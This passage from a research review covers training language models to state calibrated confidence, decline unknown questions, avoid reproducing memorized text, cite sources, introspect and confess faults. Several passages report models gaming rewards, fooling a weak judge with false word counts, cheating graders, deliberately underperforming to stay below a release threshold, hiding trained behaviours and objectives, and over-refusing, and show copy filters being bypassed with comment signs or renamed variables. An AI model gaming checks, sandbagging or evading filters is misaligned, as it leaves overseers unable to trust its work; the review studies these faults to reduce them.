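Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, applied the recipe to OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They divided arithmetic into narrow types of question, such as additions with a certain number of digits, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on 100 questions of each type. If it got 19% of a type right, they labelled every training example of that type "19%". They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 examples, mostly addition and subtraction, then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208".

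On the questions with several answers, GPT-3 had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.341 for a program that always stated the single confidence level that worked best in training. On multiplication and division, GPT-3 did no better than that program (0.155 against 0.153).

The labels limit what such training can teach, because all questions of a type share one label. "10 × 10 = 100" may be labeled with low confidence just because GPT-3 fails most multiplications of two-digit numbers. The model therefore learns to recognize difficult types of question, a visible stand-in for its own uncertainty, but isn't trained to separate right from wrong answers within a type. It did learn more than the simplest features, since a statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format did worse, although its squared error was almost as low on one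 of the two test sets.

Lin and colleagues found that the words used for confidence hardly mattered. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than labels from "lowest" to "highest". The model had apparently learned a new link between a signal and the labels, without relying on their English meanings.

### Training a model to decline

A simpler approach labels each question as known or unknown. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had three small LLaMA-type models answer every training question once. They then trained each model to give the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if its first attempt had been right, and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

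The study measured the result by average precision, which ranks answers by confidence and averages the accuracy of those above each possible threshold. On exam subjects outside the training data, LLaMA-13B scored 77.4%, compared with 67.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. On a different set of unfamiliar questions, LLaMA-7B scored 74.6%, compared with 78.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so the 13B model's gain may not come entirely from better judgement of its own errors.

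The trained models also refused 87 to 99% of questions that have no answer, such as questions about invented concepts. Models without this training refused at most 35%, even with permission to refuse. But the trigger for refusing is visible in the text of many of these questions, and a model that refused every question would have scored 100%.

Excessive refusal is the main side effect. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B in a similar way, to answer "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. Each cell of the table, calculated from their results, gives the fall in wrong answers and then the fall in right answers, both relative to the original model.

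| Method | MMLU (used in training) | ARC (unfamiliar) | TriviaQA (used in training) | Natural Questions (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to say "I don't know" | 49% / 25% | 26% / 19% | 37% / 19% | 35% / 23% |
| Training on right and wrong answers | 35% / 4% | 17% / 1% | 60% / 32% | 57% / 57% |
| Training with filtered labels | 71% / 20% | 35% / 8% | 67% / 35% | 54% / 53% |

The first two columns show multiple-choice tests. Training made the model fairly selective on these, meaning it lost wrong answers faster than right ones, and some of this carried over to unfamiliar questions. In the last column, the trained model lost right and wrong answers at the same rate. A model given only a plain instruction, without this training, was more selective there.

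Refusal doesn't account for the whole loss of right answers. Ordinary fine-tuning without any "I don't know" labels also reduced them on Natural Questions, from 40.3% to 21.0%. Llama 2 7B stayed somewhat selective on the same test, losing 61% of its wrong answers and 45% of its right ones.

Zhu and colleagues trace part of the problem to questions that have nearly identical activations in the model but opposite labels. The model can't satisfy both labels, so it also refuses some questions it could answer. The mix of examples probably added to these refusals, since there were four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary one. Their filtered version keeps only the right answers the model was most certain of and the wrong answers it was least certain of. This removes many conflicts but also leaves out confident errors, which users would most want the model to flag.

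### Why the Brier score rewards honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can train a model to state its uncertainty without a fixed confidence label for each question. The model answers, states a confidence, and receives a reward that depends on both. The reward has to favor honest statements of confidence. The Brier score does this because its expected penalty is smallest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is correct.

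Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence q. It loses (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so its expected loss is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p. With p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%. Squaring is essential here because if the penalty were the distance between confidence and outcome, the averages would be 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, and the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

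The Brier score alone has a loophole, because a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% and lose nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding one point for a right answer:

reward = 1 − (1 − q)² if right, and −q² if wrong

If the model honestly states the chance p that its answer is right, its expected reward is p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right.

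The logarithmic score also rewards truthful confidence, but it cannot replace the Brier score. Its penalty is −log of the probability given to the actual outcome, so an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. That is less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty never exceeds one point.

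*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward, written as 2q − q² for a right answer. The paper compares it with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 questions that each require combining several facts.

| Method | Exact answers | Wrong answers given more than 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5% | 88.5% |
| Rescaling the stated confidence | 24.5% | 53.4–69.4% |
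| Supervised training on confidence | 21.1–22.4% | 7.3–8.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 3.2% |

Supervised training and reinforcement learning both reduced overconfidence, but supervised training lowered accuracy somewhat while reinforcement learning raised it. The calibration error after reinforcement learning is less clear, because Guo and colleagues report 0.036 in this comparison but 0.133 elsewhere for what appears to be the same model and test.

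### What a low calibration error can hide

A model that always states its average accuracy has a calibration error of zero but can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score penalizes this. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half 30%. Always stating the average of 60% gives a Brier loss of 0.24, while stating 90% for the first half and 30% for the second lowers it to 0.15. The reward is therefore higher for a model that can tell the two groups apart, even though the calibration error is zero in both cases.

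Training can improve calibration while making discrimination worse. In their work on Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues tested a stage of supervised training on its own. On unfamiliar questions, this cut calibration error from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

Results pooled over several subjects can also mislead, because underconfidence on easy questions partly cancels overconfidence on hard ones. Guo and colleagues' trained model was right on 68.4% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA, but its average confidence there works out at only about 48%. On the harder questions, which require several facts, it was right 28.0% of the time with an average confidence of about 44%. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B the same way, its calibration error was only 0.039. But it mostly stated low confidence and got only 21.1% of the questions right, so the low error is weak evidence that it could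 recognize its own mistakes.

Wang and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning may settle for a few common values. Before training, fewer than 5% of the answers from three models carried a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. The model learns only from values it actually tries, and the push towards or away from a value is proportional to how often the model states it:

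push on value i = (probability of stating i) × (expected reward for i − average reward)

A value that the model states once in 1,000 answers therefore gets very little push, however good it would be.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised training stage that spreads out the model's confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer's label is halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, its right answers are labelled 65% and its wrong ones 15%. The labels thus separate right answers from wrong ones while still averaging 30%. Wang and colleagues train the model on equal numbers of examples for each label. They train it to imitate the reasoning only in right answers, so that it learns to give its wrong answers low confidence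 without learning to reproduce them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in two separate experiments, one on mathematics problems and the other on HotpotQA, a set of questions with accompanying paragraphs. They sometimes removed the paragraphs relevant to a question. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for familiar subjects and the second is the average over unfamiliar ones, such as trivia for a model trained on mathematics.

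| Model and training subject | Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Right answers only | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| | With Brier score | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.03 / 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Right answers only | 72.9% / 52.5% | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.26 / 0.49 |
| | With Brier score | 72.7% / 50.9% | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.25 |
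| | With supervised stage first | 72.2% / 43.8% | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.08 / 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Right answers only | 64.2% / 43.9% | 0.73 / 0.64 | 0.32 / 0.52 |
| | With Brier score | 65.3% / 44.0% | 0.82 / 0.69 | 0.14 / 0.31 |
| | With CalibSFT first | 67.2% / 45.7% | 0.86 / 0.71 | 0.09 / 0.18 |

The Brier reward barely reduced accuracy on familiar subjects. It also raised AUROC for Qwen3-8B, although Wang and colleagues saw no rise while monitoring training, so the few dominant values did not prevent all learning. Damani and colleagues' supervised stage caused the clearest loss, cutting accuracy on unfamiliar subjects by 7 points compared with the Brier reward alone. They suspect that this stage erased some of the model's knowledge. CalibSFT caused no such loss, possibly because its training examples were the model's own answers.

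The gains shrink on unfamiliar subjects, except after training on HotpotQA, when the model separated right from wrong answers almost equally well everywhere. Part of the trigger was visible in that training, because a model can often detect that a relevant paragraph is missing. The skill still carried over to trivia questions with no paragraphs. Less carried over after training on mathematics. Under the normal curves used earlier, the best Qwen3-8B version could flag wrong answers more often than right ones by at most 56 percentage points in mathematics and 31 on unfamiliar subjects.

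Other work also finds that transfer depends on how far apart the subjects are. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence probes work reasonably well on new questions from the same domain, but not consistently when moved from facts to mathematics. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable gain from moving confidence information between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. The benefit did carry over to science and trivia questions, where calibration error was lower than with the best method that asks for confidence only once.

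Instructing a model to analyse its uncertainty reduced calibration error much less than training it with the Brier score. When Damani and colleagues gave this instruction to the model trained only for right answers, asking for the analysis before a stated confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score reached 0.09 even without the analysis.

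### A better signal or a better readout?

Training could improve a model's stated confidence by strengthening the internal trace of its uncertainty, by making its statements better reflect a trace that already exists, or by making the model sound more cautious in general. More cautious phrasing alone would leave AUROC unchanged, so it can't explain the gains in the table.

Some of the evidence suggests that training teaches a model to report information it already has. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, the stated confidence of the model trained only for right answers predicted whether it was right no better than chance. But the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answers already contained that information, with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for the stated confidence of the model trained with the Brier reward. Lin and colleagues found that 50 examples in the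 prompt worked almost as well as full training, which would be surprising if GPT-3 had to develop a new signal.

Guo and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B at the point where it writes its confidence by converting the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next digit. Before training, right and wrong answers both led to high digits in the final layers. After training, many wrong answers led to low digits instead. The overall arrangement of the activations at this point had hardly changed in any layer, and the words of the reasoning were about as likely as before. They conclude that training sharpened a structure that already existed.

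They also replaced activations to find out where the confidence comes from. Replacing activations at the confidence digit had almost no effect, while replacing them at random points in the reasoning had a larger effect. This suggests that the model builds up its assessment over the whole answer and writes it down at the end. But a similar overall arrangement of activations doesn't rule out a small, important change in the signal. A more direct test would fit one probe to the model's activations before training and another afterwards. If both probes distinguished errors from correct answers equally well while the stated confidence improved, the gain would come from how the model reports the signal.

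A second experiment in the same paper is closer to "flag when unsure". Guo and colleagues trained the model to write a marker whenever it was uncertain during its reasoning, with these rewards:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. The marker therefore raises the expected score when p is below about 57%, so "unsure" means that p is below that threshold.

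When told to use the marker if uncertain, the untrained model wrote it in 39% of its wrong answers and 8% of its right ones. After training, the rates were 76% and 36%. The difference grew from 31 to 40 points, but the sensitivity d′ fell slightly, from 1.13 to 1.07. By this measure, the trained model used the marker much more often but was no better at distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones. The comparison is imperfect because accuracy also rose from 29.7% to 46.6%, and the remaining errors may have been harder to detect.

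The trained model's markers captured only part of the information about errors that a probe could already find in the untrained model's activations. The reported precision and recall imply that the probe flagged about 86% of the untrained model's wrong answers and 28% of its right ones, a difference of 57 points.

Some models' stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as a probe on their activations does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in a forecasting model, and both had an AUROC of about 0.76. The stated confidence was just on the wrong scale, since forecasts given at 93% were right only 70% of the time. On questions from one unfamiliar news source, however, the AUROC of the stated confidence fell to 0.59.

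Training a model to report its uncertainty better can also fail. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a planned attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state how consistent its answers were. That attempt failed, and the researchers found a version that worked only afterwards. Miao and Ungar instead used a probe to read the model's estimate of its success and steered its stated confidence to match, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

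*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found an especially large improvement, with the correlation between confidence and accuracy rising from 0.04 to 0.73 after models learned to predict their own accuracy. But the first figure comes from confidence stated in words and the second from a probe trained together with the model, so the increase reflects both a change in the model and a change in how confidence was measured. The paper also found that the trained confidence relies on different signals depending on how similar a question is to the training questions. A model may therefore appear to have one general sense of its uncertainty while using different cues for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

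### Labels that go stale

A label such as "I don't know" describes the model at the time of measurement, and training changes what the model knows. Zhu and colleagues tested this by briefly fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well. On exam questions, where the score was the probability the model assigned to the right answer, up to 69% of the questions that had scored below 50% improved. On TriviaQA, where the score was the share of right answers in ten attempts, only 12 to 23% of the low-scoring questions improved. A higher score doesn't always mean that the model now knows the answer, but some of the labels would now be wrong, and further training on them would teach the model to decline questions it could answer. The filtered version in the earlier table drops any low-scoring question whose score rises after this brief fine-tuning.

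R-Tuning trains a model on both the correct answer and the words "I am unsure" after it when the model doesn't know the answer to a question. If the model learns the answer from this training, "I am unsure" becomes false.

Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because it scores each new answer as the model changes. Damani and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason their method transfers well. Once this training ends, teaching the model new facts or rewarding it only for right answers changes its error rate without updating its confidence. In Damani and colleagues' comparison, rewarding only right answers on HotpotQA raised the base model's calibration error on unfamiliar subjects from 0.40 to 0.46, which gives some reason for concern. They did not apply that reward to a model that had already learned to state its confidence, so how quickly the skill would fade is unknown.

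## Can training tie behaviour to the source of a text or to an internal state?

Researchers can label memorized passages much as they label errors, by testing the model. They give the model the start of a passage that was probably in its training data and check whether the model continues it word for word. *ParaPO* describes a method that uses such labels to train models not to copy.

### Training a preference for paraphrases

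The researchers took a million documents from a public collection of web pages. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of each and compared its next 32 tokens with the real ones. They kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most accurately and had Llama 3.1 70B paraphrase each of them. They then used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the paraphrase y to the original x. For each pair, this training minimizes

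loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) − log(π(x) ÷ π₀(x))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, π₀ is the probability it assigned before training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss depends only on how much training has changed these probabilities. At first both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the original by 10 and raises that of the paraphrase by 10, the loss falls to 0.13.

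In a controllable version, the researchers randomly put "Copying: No" or "Copying: Yes" before each pair, and reversed the preference in pairs labelled "Yes". They also mixed in ordinary preference data to preserve the model's other abilities. The table shows the results for Tulu3-8B.

| Model and prompt | Web copying | Copying in creative writing | Quotation on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no instruction | 19.9 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
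| Original, told not to copy | 16.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Trained, "Copying: Yes" | 16.1 | 8.6 | 27.5 |
| Trained, "Copying: No" | 7.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |

Web copying is the percentage of web passages that the model continued mostly word for word. The creative score is the percentage of 11-word sequences in its stories, poems and speeches that also occur in a large text collection. Quotation is the percentage of well-known books and poems whose openings it could mostly reproduce when asked for them by title.

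The plain instruction had the largest effect on quotation, where it was least needed. It cut quotation by 38%, web copying by 20% and copying in creative writing by only 3%. It is obvious from a request for a named poem that the answer will be a copy, but not from a request for a new story. So the untrained model responded mainly to the visible form of the trigger.

After training, the instruction also affected the hidden form. The last two rows come from the same weights, so the prompt accounts for the whole difference between them. But copying in creative writing, which is closest to what companies worry about, was only 27% lower under "No" than under "Yes".

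"Copying: No" also made the model worse at following other instructions. It scored 71.9 on IFEval, which checks explicit constraints such as length, compared with 78.2 for the original model. On AlpacaEval 2, which rates replies to general requests, it scored 23.9, compared with 32.8. Without the ordinary preference data, "No" reduced web copying to 0.1, but the AlpacaEval score fell to 5.2. The prompt changed much more than copied passages, and part of its effect on copying was probably an average shift in the model's outputs.

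The researchers tested only these two fixed prompts, so the trained model may not respond to "do not repeat your training data". In the GPT-3 experiment on confidence, arbitrary names worked as well as meaningful labels. A model could similarly learn to respond to "Copying: No" without connecting it to other wordings of the same request.

### Memorized or just probable?

As a control, the researchers also trained models on random web passages instead of memorized ones, again with a paraphrase of each as the preferred text. This separates the effect of the labels from that of a general preference for paraphrases. The results are for the base model Llama 3.1 8B.

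| Passages used in training | Web copying | Book copying | Copying in creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 |
| Random | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 |
| Memorized | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 |

Random passages achieved about a fifth of the reduction for books, half for creative writing, and three quarters for web pages. So the labels made a large difference for books, but much of the improvement on web pages didn't depend on telling the model which passages it had memorized.

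To see what the model had learned, the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to 10,000 new web documents before and after training. Most probabilities hardly changed. The largest drops were mainly in passages that had been very probable. *ParaPO* interprets this as a sign that the passages were memorized, but a passage can also be probable because it is easy to predict.

The labels can't separate these cases either, because they show only that a model can continue a passage. Liu and colleagues showed that models can complete passages that researchers have deleted from the training data. The simplest interpretation of the results is that the model learned to avoid text it would otherwise produce with high confidence. High confidence is a more practical trigger than whether the text was in the training data, but it would also make the model avoid some harmless text, such as the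 standard wording of a settings file.

One could test this by applying ParaPO to the models that Liu and colleagues trained without certain passages. If ParaPO lowered the probability of the deleted passages as much as that of equally probable passages still in the training data, the model would be responding to a passage's probability rather than to whether it was in the data.

ParaPO also affected long matches more than short ones. In stories by Tulu3-8B, it lowered the share of 11-word sequences found elsewhere from 7.5% to 3.8%, while the share of five-word sequences stayed at about 97%. The researchers suspect that the model starts to repeat a memorized text and departs from it after several words. But general rewording could also explain the pattern, as with the prompt that Aerni and colleagues tested.

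### Attaching sources to facts

Testing a model can reveal what it has memorized, but usually not where it learned a fact. Developers can supply the source during training. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tried this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), using 100,000 invented documents. Each contained facts about two to four fictional people, such as where they worked, and no fact appeared in more than one document. The documents had identifiers made from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

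The researchers trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents and their identifiers. They then used questions about half of the documents to teach it to cite an identifier after each answer, and tested it on questions about the other half.

When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model rarely cited the right document. Khalifa and colleagues think the model linked the identifier to the document as a whole and not to the individual facts. When they put the identifier after every sentence, the model cited the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly, or about 42% of all questions. With random eight-digit identifiers, the figure was still 39.8%, so the model wasn't just guessing from surnames. But the method lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

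Citing real documents was much harder. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, and identified each by its title. When the title came at the end of each chunk of training text, only 2.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's citations were correct on questions about scientific papers. Putting the title after every fact, as Khalifa and colleagues had done, raised this to 2.5%.

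It rose to 32.6% when Huang and colleagues added training examples written by other models. Some examples gave a title and asked about facts in the document, while others gave facts and asked for the title. The added examples contained about seven times as much text as the original documents.

A further test on the fictional documents shows why repetition alone didn't work. After more passes through the training data, the model's success at naming the title of a full document rose from 27.0% to 74.6%. But when it was given a question and its own answer, its success fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. The weights contained the link between text and title, but the model could use it only when given the full text. With the added examples, it succeeded 95.2% of the time on full documents and 54.2% on its own answers.

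A model with this training might still be unable to obey "ignore what you learned from source X". It learns to cite a document that supports the answer, which may not be the document it learned the fact from. In Khalifa and colleagues' data these are the same document because every fact has one source, but many real facts have several. Huang and colleagues' model had probably been trained on much of Wikipedia before it was trained on the labelled copies, so a correct citation might name a page that only repeated what the model had already learned. Neither group tested whether a model could answer as if it had never seen a source.

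### Training models to report on themselves

A researcher can also train a model to describe its own states or habits if the correct description is known for each training example. The table compares four ways of obtaining these descriptions, from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) and *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives results on cases held out of training.

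| Study and model | What the model reports | Source of the labels | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, GPT-4o | A property of the answer it would give, such as its second letter | Its recorded answers | 32.6% correct | 49.4% correct |
| Plunkett and colleagues, GPT-4o | How much weight it gives each factor in a decision | Random weights the researchers trained into it | Correlation of 0.54 | Correlation of 0.74 |
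| Fonseca Rivera and Africa, Qwen2.5-32B | Whether a researcher has injected a concept | The researchers' own injections | 7.9% detected | 95.5% detected |
| Shenoy and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | A habit it learned in fine-tuning | Habits the researchers trained into it | Under 10% reported | 77.3% reported |

Training clearly works in each case, but the held-out cases resemble the training cases. Nobody has labels for the states that an instruction such as "tell me if the hint influenced you" refers to, so the skill would have to generalize to them from labelled states.

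Binder and colleagues also tested whether the reports depended on the model's own workings. They trained GPT-4o on the same records of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour that Llama had been trained on. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time, compared with 48.5% for Llama itself. Since GPT-4o is the stronger model, Llama must have had information that the training examples didn't provide. They suggest that Llama computes its answer internally and then reads the property from that answer.

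This would explain why the skill didn't extend to long answers. For instance, models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write any better than by always giving the most common response. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" Its accuracy was 74.5%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, but GPT-4o, trained to predict the same thing about Llama, reached 76.5%. Visible features of the questions can therefore explain Llama's accuracy.

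The experiment by Plunkett and colleagues comes closer to the causes of a decision. They trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character had randomly assigned preferences about factors like ceiling height, so the model could not have guessed them from common sense. Training it to report the preferences of half the characters made its reports about the other half more accurate.

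The training also improved reports about new characters whose preferences had not been trained into the model, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. This is the best evidence here that the skill can carry over to untrained states. However, these preferences were not randomly assigned, so the test doesn't rule out guessing. A model may choose a cereal for Jean Valjean by guessing what he would like, then report that guess without using any information about how it made the choice. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect. Even an accurate report of average weights would not show a user whether an applicant's name changed a particular hiring decision.

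The detectors trained by Fonseca Rivera and Africa were more accurate but narrower. They produced no false alarms when nothing was injected, and they worked on new concepts. They detected at least 64% of vectors produced by other methods when these pointed in a similar direction to the training vectors, but at most 9% when the directions were very different. Some of this narrowness was deliberate, because part of the training taught the models to report nothing after a random injection. The models therefore learned to respond to a certain family of changes in their activations rather than to any change.

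Learning to detect and report injections didn't help the models resist them. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's tests, injections meant to push Gemma 2 9B towards wrong answers succeeded 39.6% of the time after the training, up from 14.1% before it. Part of the increase arose because strong injections tended to make untrained models write nonsense, while trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also cut Gemma's score on a mathematics test from 82.8% to 13.0%.

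Shenoy and colleagues trained one *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, on hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B with different habits, such as adding mistakes when asked to correct spelling. The adapter makes a copy describe its habit when asked. It also worked on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide their behaviour. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool.

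The adapter worked less well when the model already had a habit before the adapter's training began. Models reported the habit in 8–10% of their answers, compared with 22–26% when the researchers added the same habit afterwards. Most users would want to know about the habits a model already had. The adapter may have learned mainly to describe differences from the original model, though models still sometimes reported the earlier habits.

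### Labels from ordinary activity

Researchers know the correct labels for implanted habits and injected concepts because they created them. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) instead takes its labels from states that occur whenever a model runs. Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. A researcher can record which expert a layer ranked highest for the word "cat" and train the model to report it. With 256 experts in a layer, a random guess is right 0.4% of the time. Geiping also trained models to report the entropy of their next-token predictions, which could serve as the trigger for an instruction such as "flag when unsure".

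Geiping found that models could learn such reports without losing other abilities. The labels come from the model as it changes during training, so they don't go stale. Geiping argues that a model could learn to match stale labels only by guessing from the text.

Fresh labels don't rule out such guessing. If a layer nearly always sent "cat" to the same expert, a model could learn this as a fact about the word, without access to the choice made in a particular sentence. Even an accurate report of entropy would miss fabricated answers with low entropy.

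### Training models to confess

For many faults, developers have no reliable label showing that a model broke an instruction, so they cannot penalize it directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that does not require such labels. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, it received another message asking it to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it had followed each one, and mention any uncertainties. A second model scored this confession only for honesty. The score did not affect the reward for the original answer, so the model lost none of that reward by admitting a fault.

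An honest confession can earn the first model more reward than a false one even if the second model sometimes makes mistakes. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so cheating earns more. A confession that falsely denies cheating may also fool the judge 50% of the time, but the model can easily prove that it cheated by pointing to the trick. If the judge accepts this proof more than half the time, the honest confession earns more.

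An OpenAI experiment supports the argument. A model was asked for sentences of exact lengths, and the judge scoring them was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing a false word count after each sentence. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure. However, the evidence of failure was in the model's own answer, where it could count the words.

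Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, which seems to mean 4.4% of all answers rather than of the faulty ones. In that case, if the model had broken an instruction in 20% of its answers, it would have failed to confess 22% of those faults. OpenAI reports that almost all of the unconfessed faults involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model had not noticed. Training seems to have fixed most of the cases where the model knew about a fault and didn't report it, but not those where it didn't notice the fault.

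*Spilling the Beans* (2025) also improved disclosure, with only 770 training examples. The researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes, and the models then also admitted to hidden objectives, even when told to keep them secret. The habit of admitting things carried over, but the models didn't have to discover anything about themselves, because the objectives were written in the system prompt.

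Confessions were less useful for explaining causes. In a test described by Barak and colleagues, the prompt said that developers would not release the model if it scored above 50%. The model sometimes admitted to giving wrong answers without saying that it did so to stay below the limit. In other tests, a monitoring model judged whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. It often did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning, though a model influenced by a hint hasn't necessarily done anything wrong that it should confess.

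Barak and colleagues point out that a model writing a confession can draw on its activations from the original answer, which another model could not do. They have not yet tested whether this helps. One test would be to show the model another model's answers as if it had written them, and have it confess to their faults. If these confessions were as accurate as those about its own answers, the model would not need those activations, and a separate model could do the same job by reading the answers.

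## What works when the model cannot perceive the trigger?

Developers can have a separate model read the answers, which works even if the first model cannot perceive the trigger. They can also use simpler programs to look for the trigger, train the first model so that it has less to hold back, or rewrite the instruction so that its trigger is visible to that model.

### Checking each word against a list

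Developers often have a list of a model's training texts. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) presents MemFree, a filter that uses such a list to check every token before the model writes it.

Suppose the list contains the sequence "the best of times" and the model has written "It was the best of". The most likely next word is "times". MemFree sets the probability of "times" to zero because it would complete a listed sequence. The model then chooses from the remaining words and might write "days" instead.

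The real filter stored sequences of 10 tokens in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that always recognizes a stored sequence but occasionally matches one that was never stored. For an 800-gigabyte text collection, the filter took up 40.5 gigabytes, or 1.6 gigabytes without the sequences that occur only once. The smaller version can miss text that appears only once in the training data, which is true of some of the long passages that Barmina and colleagues found in Comma's outputs.

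MemFree guarantees only that the model never writes a listed sequence exactly. Once the model has written "days", the next three sequences of four words all contain that word, so none of them is on the list. The model can then return to the original text until it is about to complete another listed sequence. With sequences of 10 tokens, changing one token in ten is enough to avoid every listed sequence, so the model can still reproduce 90% of a passage.

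Ippolito and colleagues saw this happen in models with up to 6 billion parameters. The outputs were nearly identical to the originals except for misspellings, extra spaces or "&" in place of "and". The models could have done this without detecting the filter. When MemFree removes the most likely token, the next most likely is often a variant of it, and the memorized passage may still be the most likely continuation.

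In Wei and colleagues' test of memorized news articles, MemFree raised the win rate from 19.6% to 24.8%, far less than the best system prompt did. Refusals score better on this measure because they share almost no words with the original, while a filtered copy may still resemble it closely. MemFree lowered the model's score for knowledge of facts in those articles by 4.3 points, compared with 7.1 for the prompt.

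### Matching public code

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, has a filter of this kind. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the first version came out in June 2022 and let users block suggestions of at least 150 characters that matched public code. GitHub now compares each suggestion and its surrounding code against an index of all public repositories on its site. In "Block" mode, GitHub hides matches and near matches. Typically, fewer than 1% of suggestions match.

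Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot's early filter on a famous function from the video game *Quake*. Copilot stopped before completing the function when they typed its opening lines, but it wrote the rest when they put a comment sign before each line or gave the variables French names. The current filter may do better, since it also looks for near matches.

Copilot's filter checks whether code matches an index of public code on GitHub, not whether it was in the training data. It misses code from private repositories and other websites, and because the index is updated only every few months, it also misses recently published code. It can also block code that the model wrote without having seen the matching file. A company worried about licences may prefer this trigger, because a match can cause trouble whether or not the model copied the code.

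Microsoft offers a similar filter for text. It treats more than 11 words of a song's lyrics as harmful, and more than 200 characters copied from a news article or substantially similar to part of one. Its filter for code can't check for newer code, because its index stops at 6 April 2023.

### Letting a probe switch on a correction

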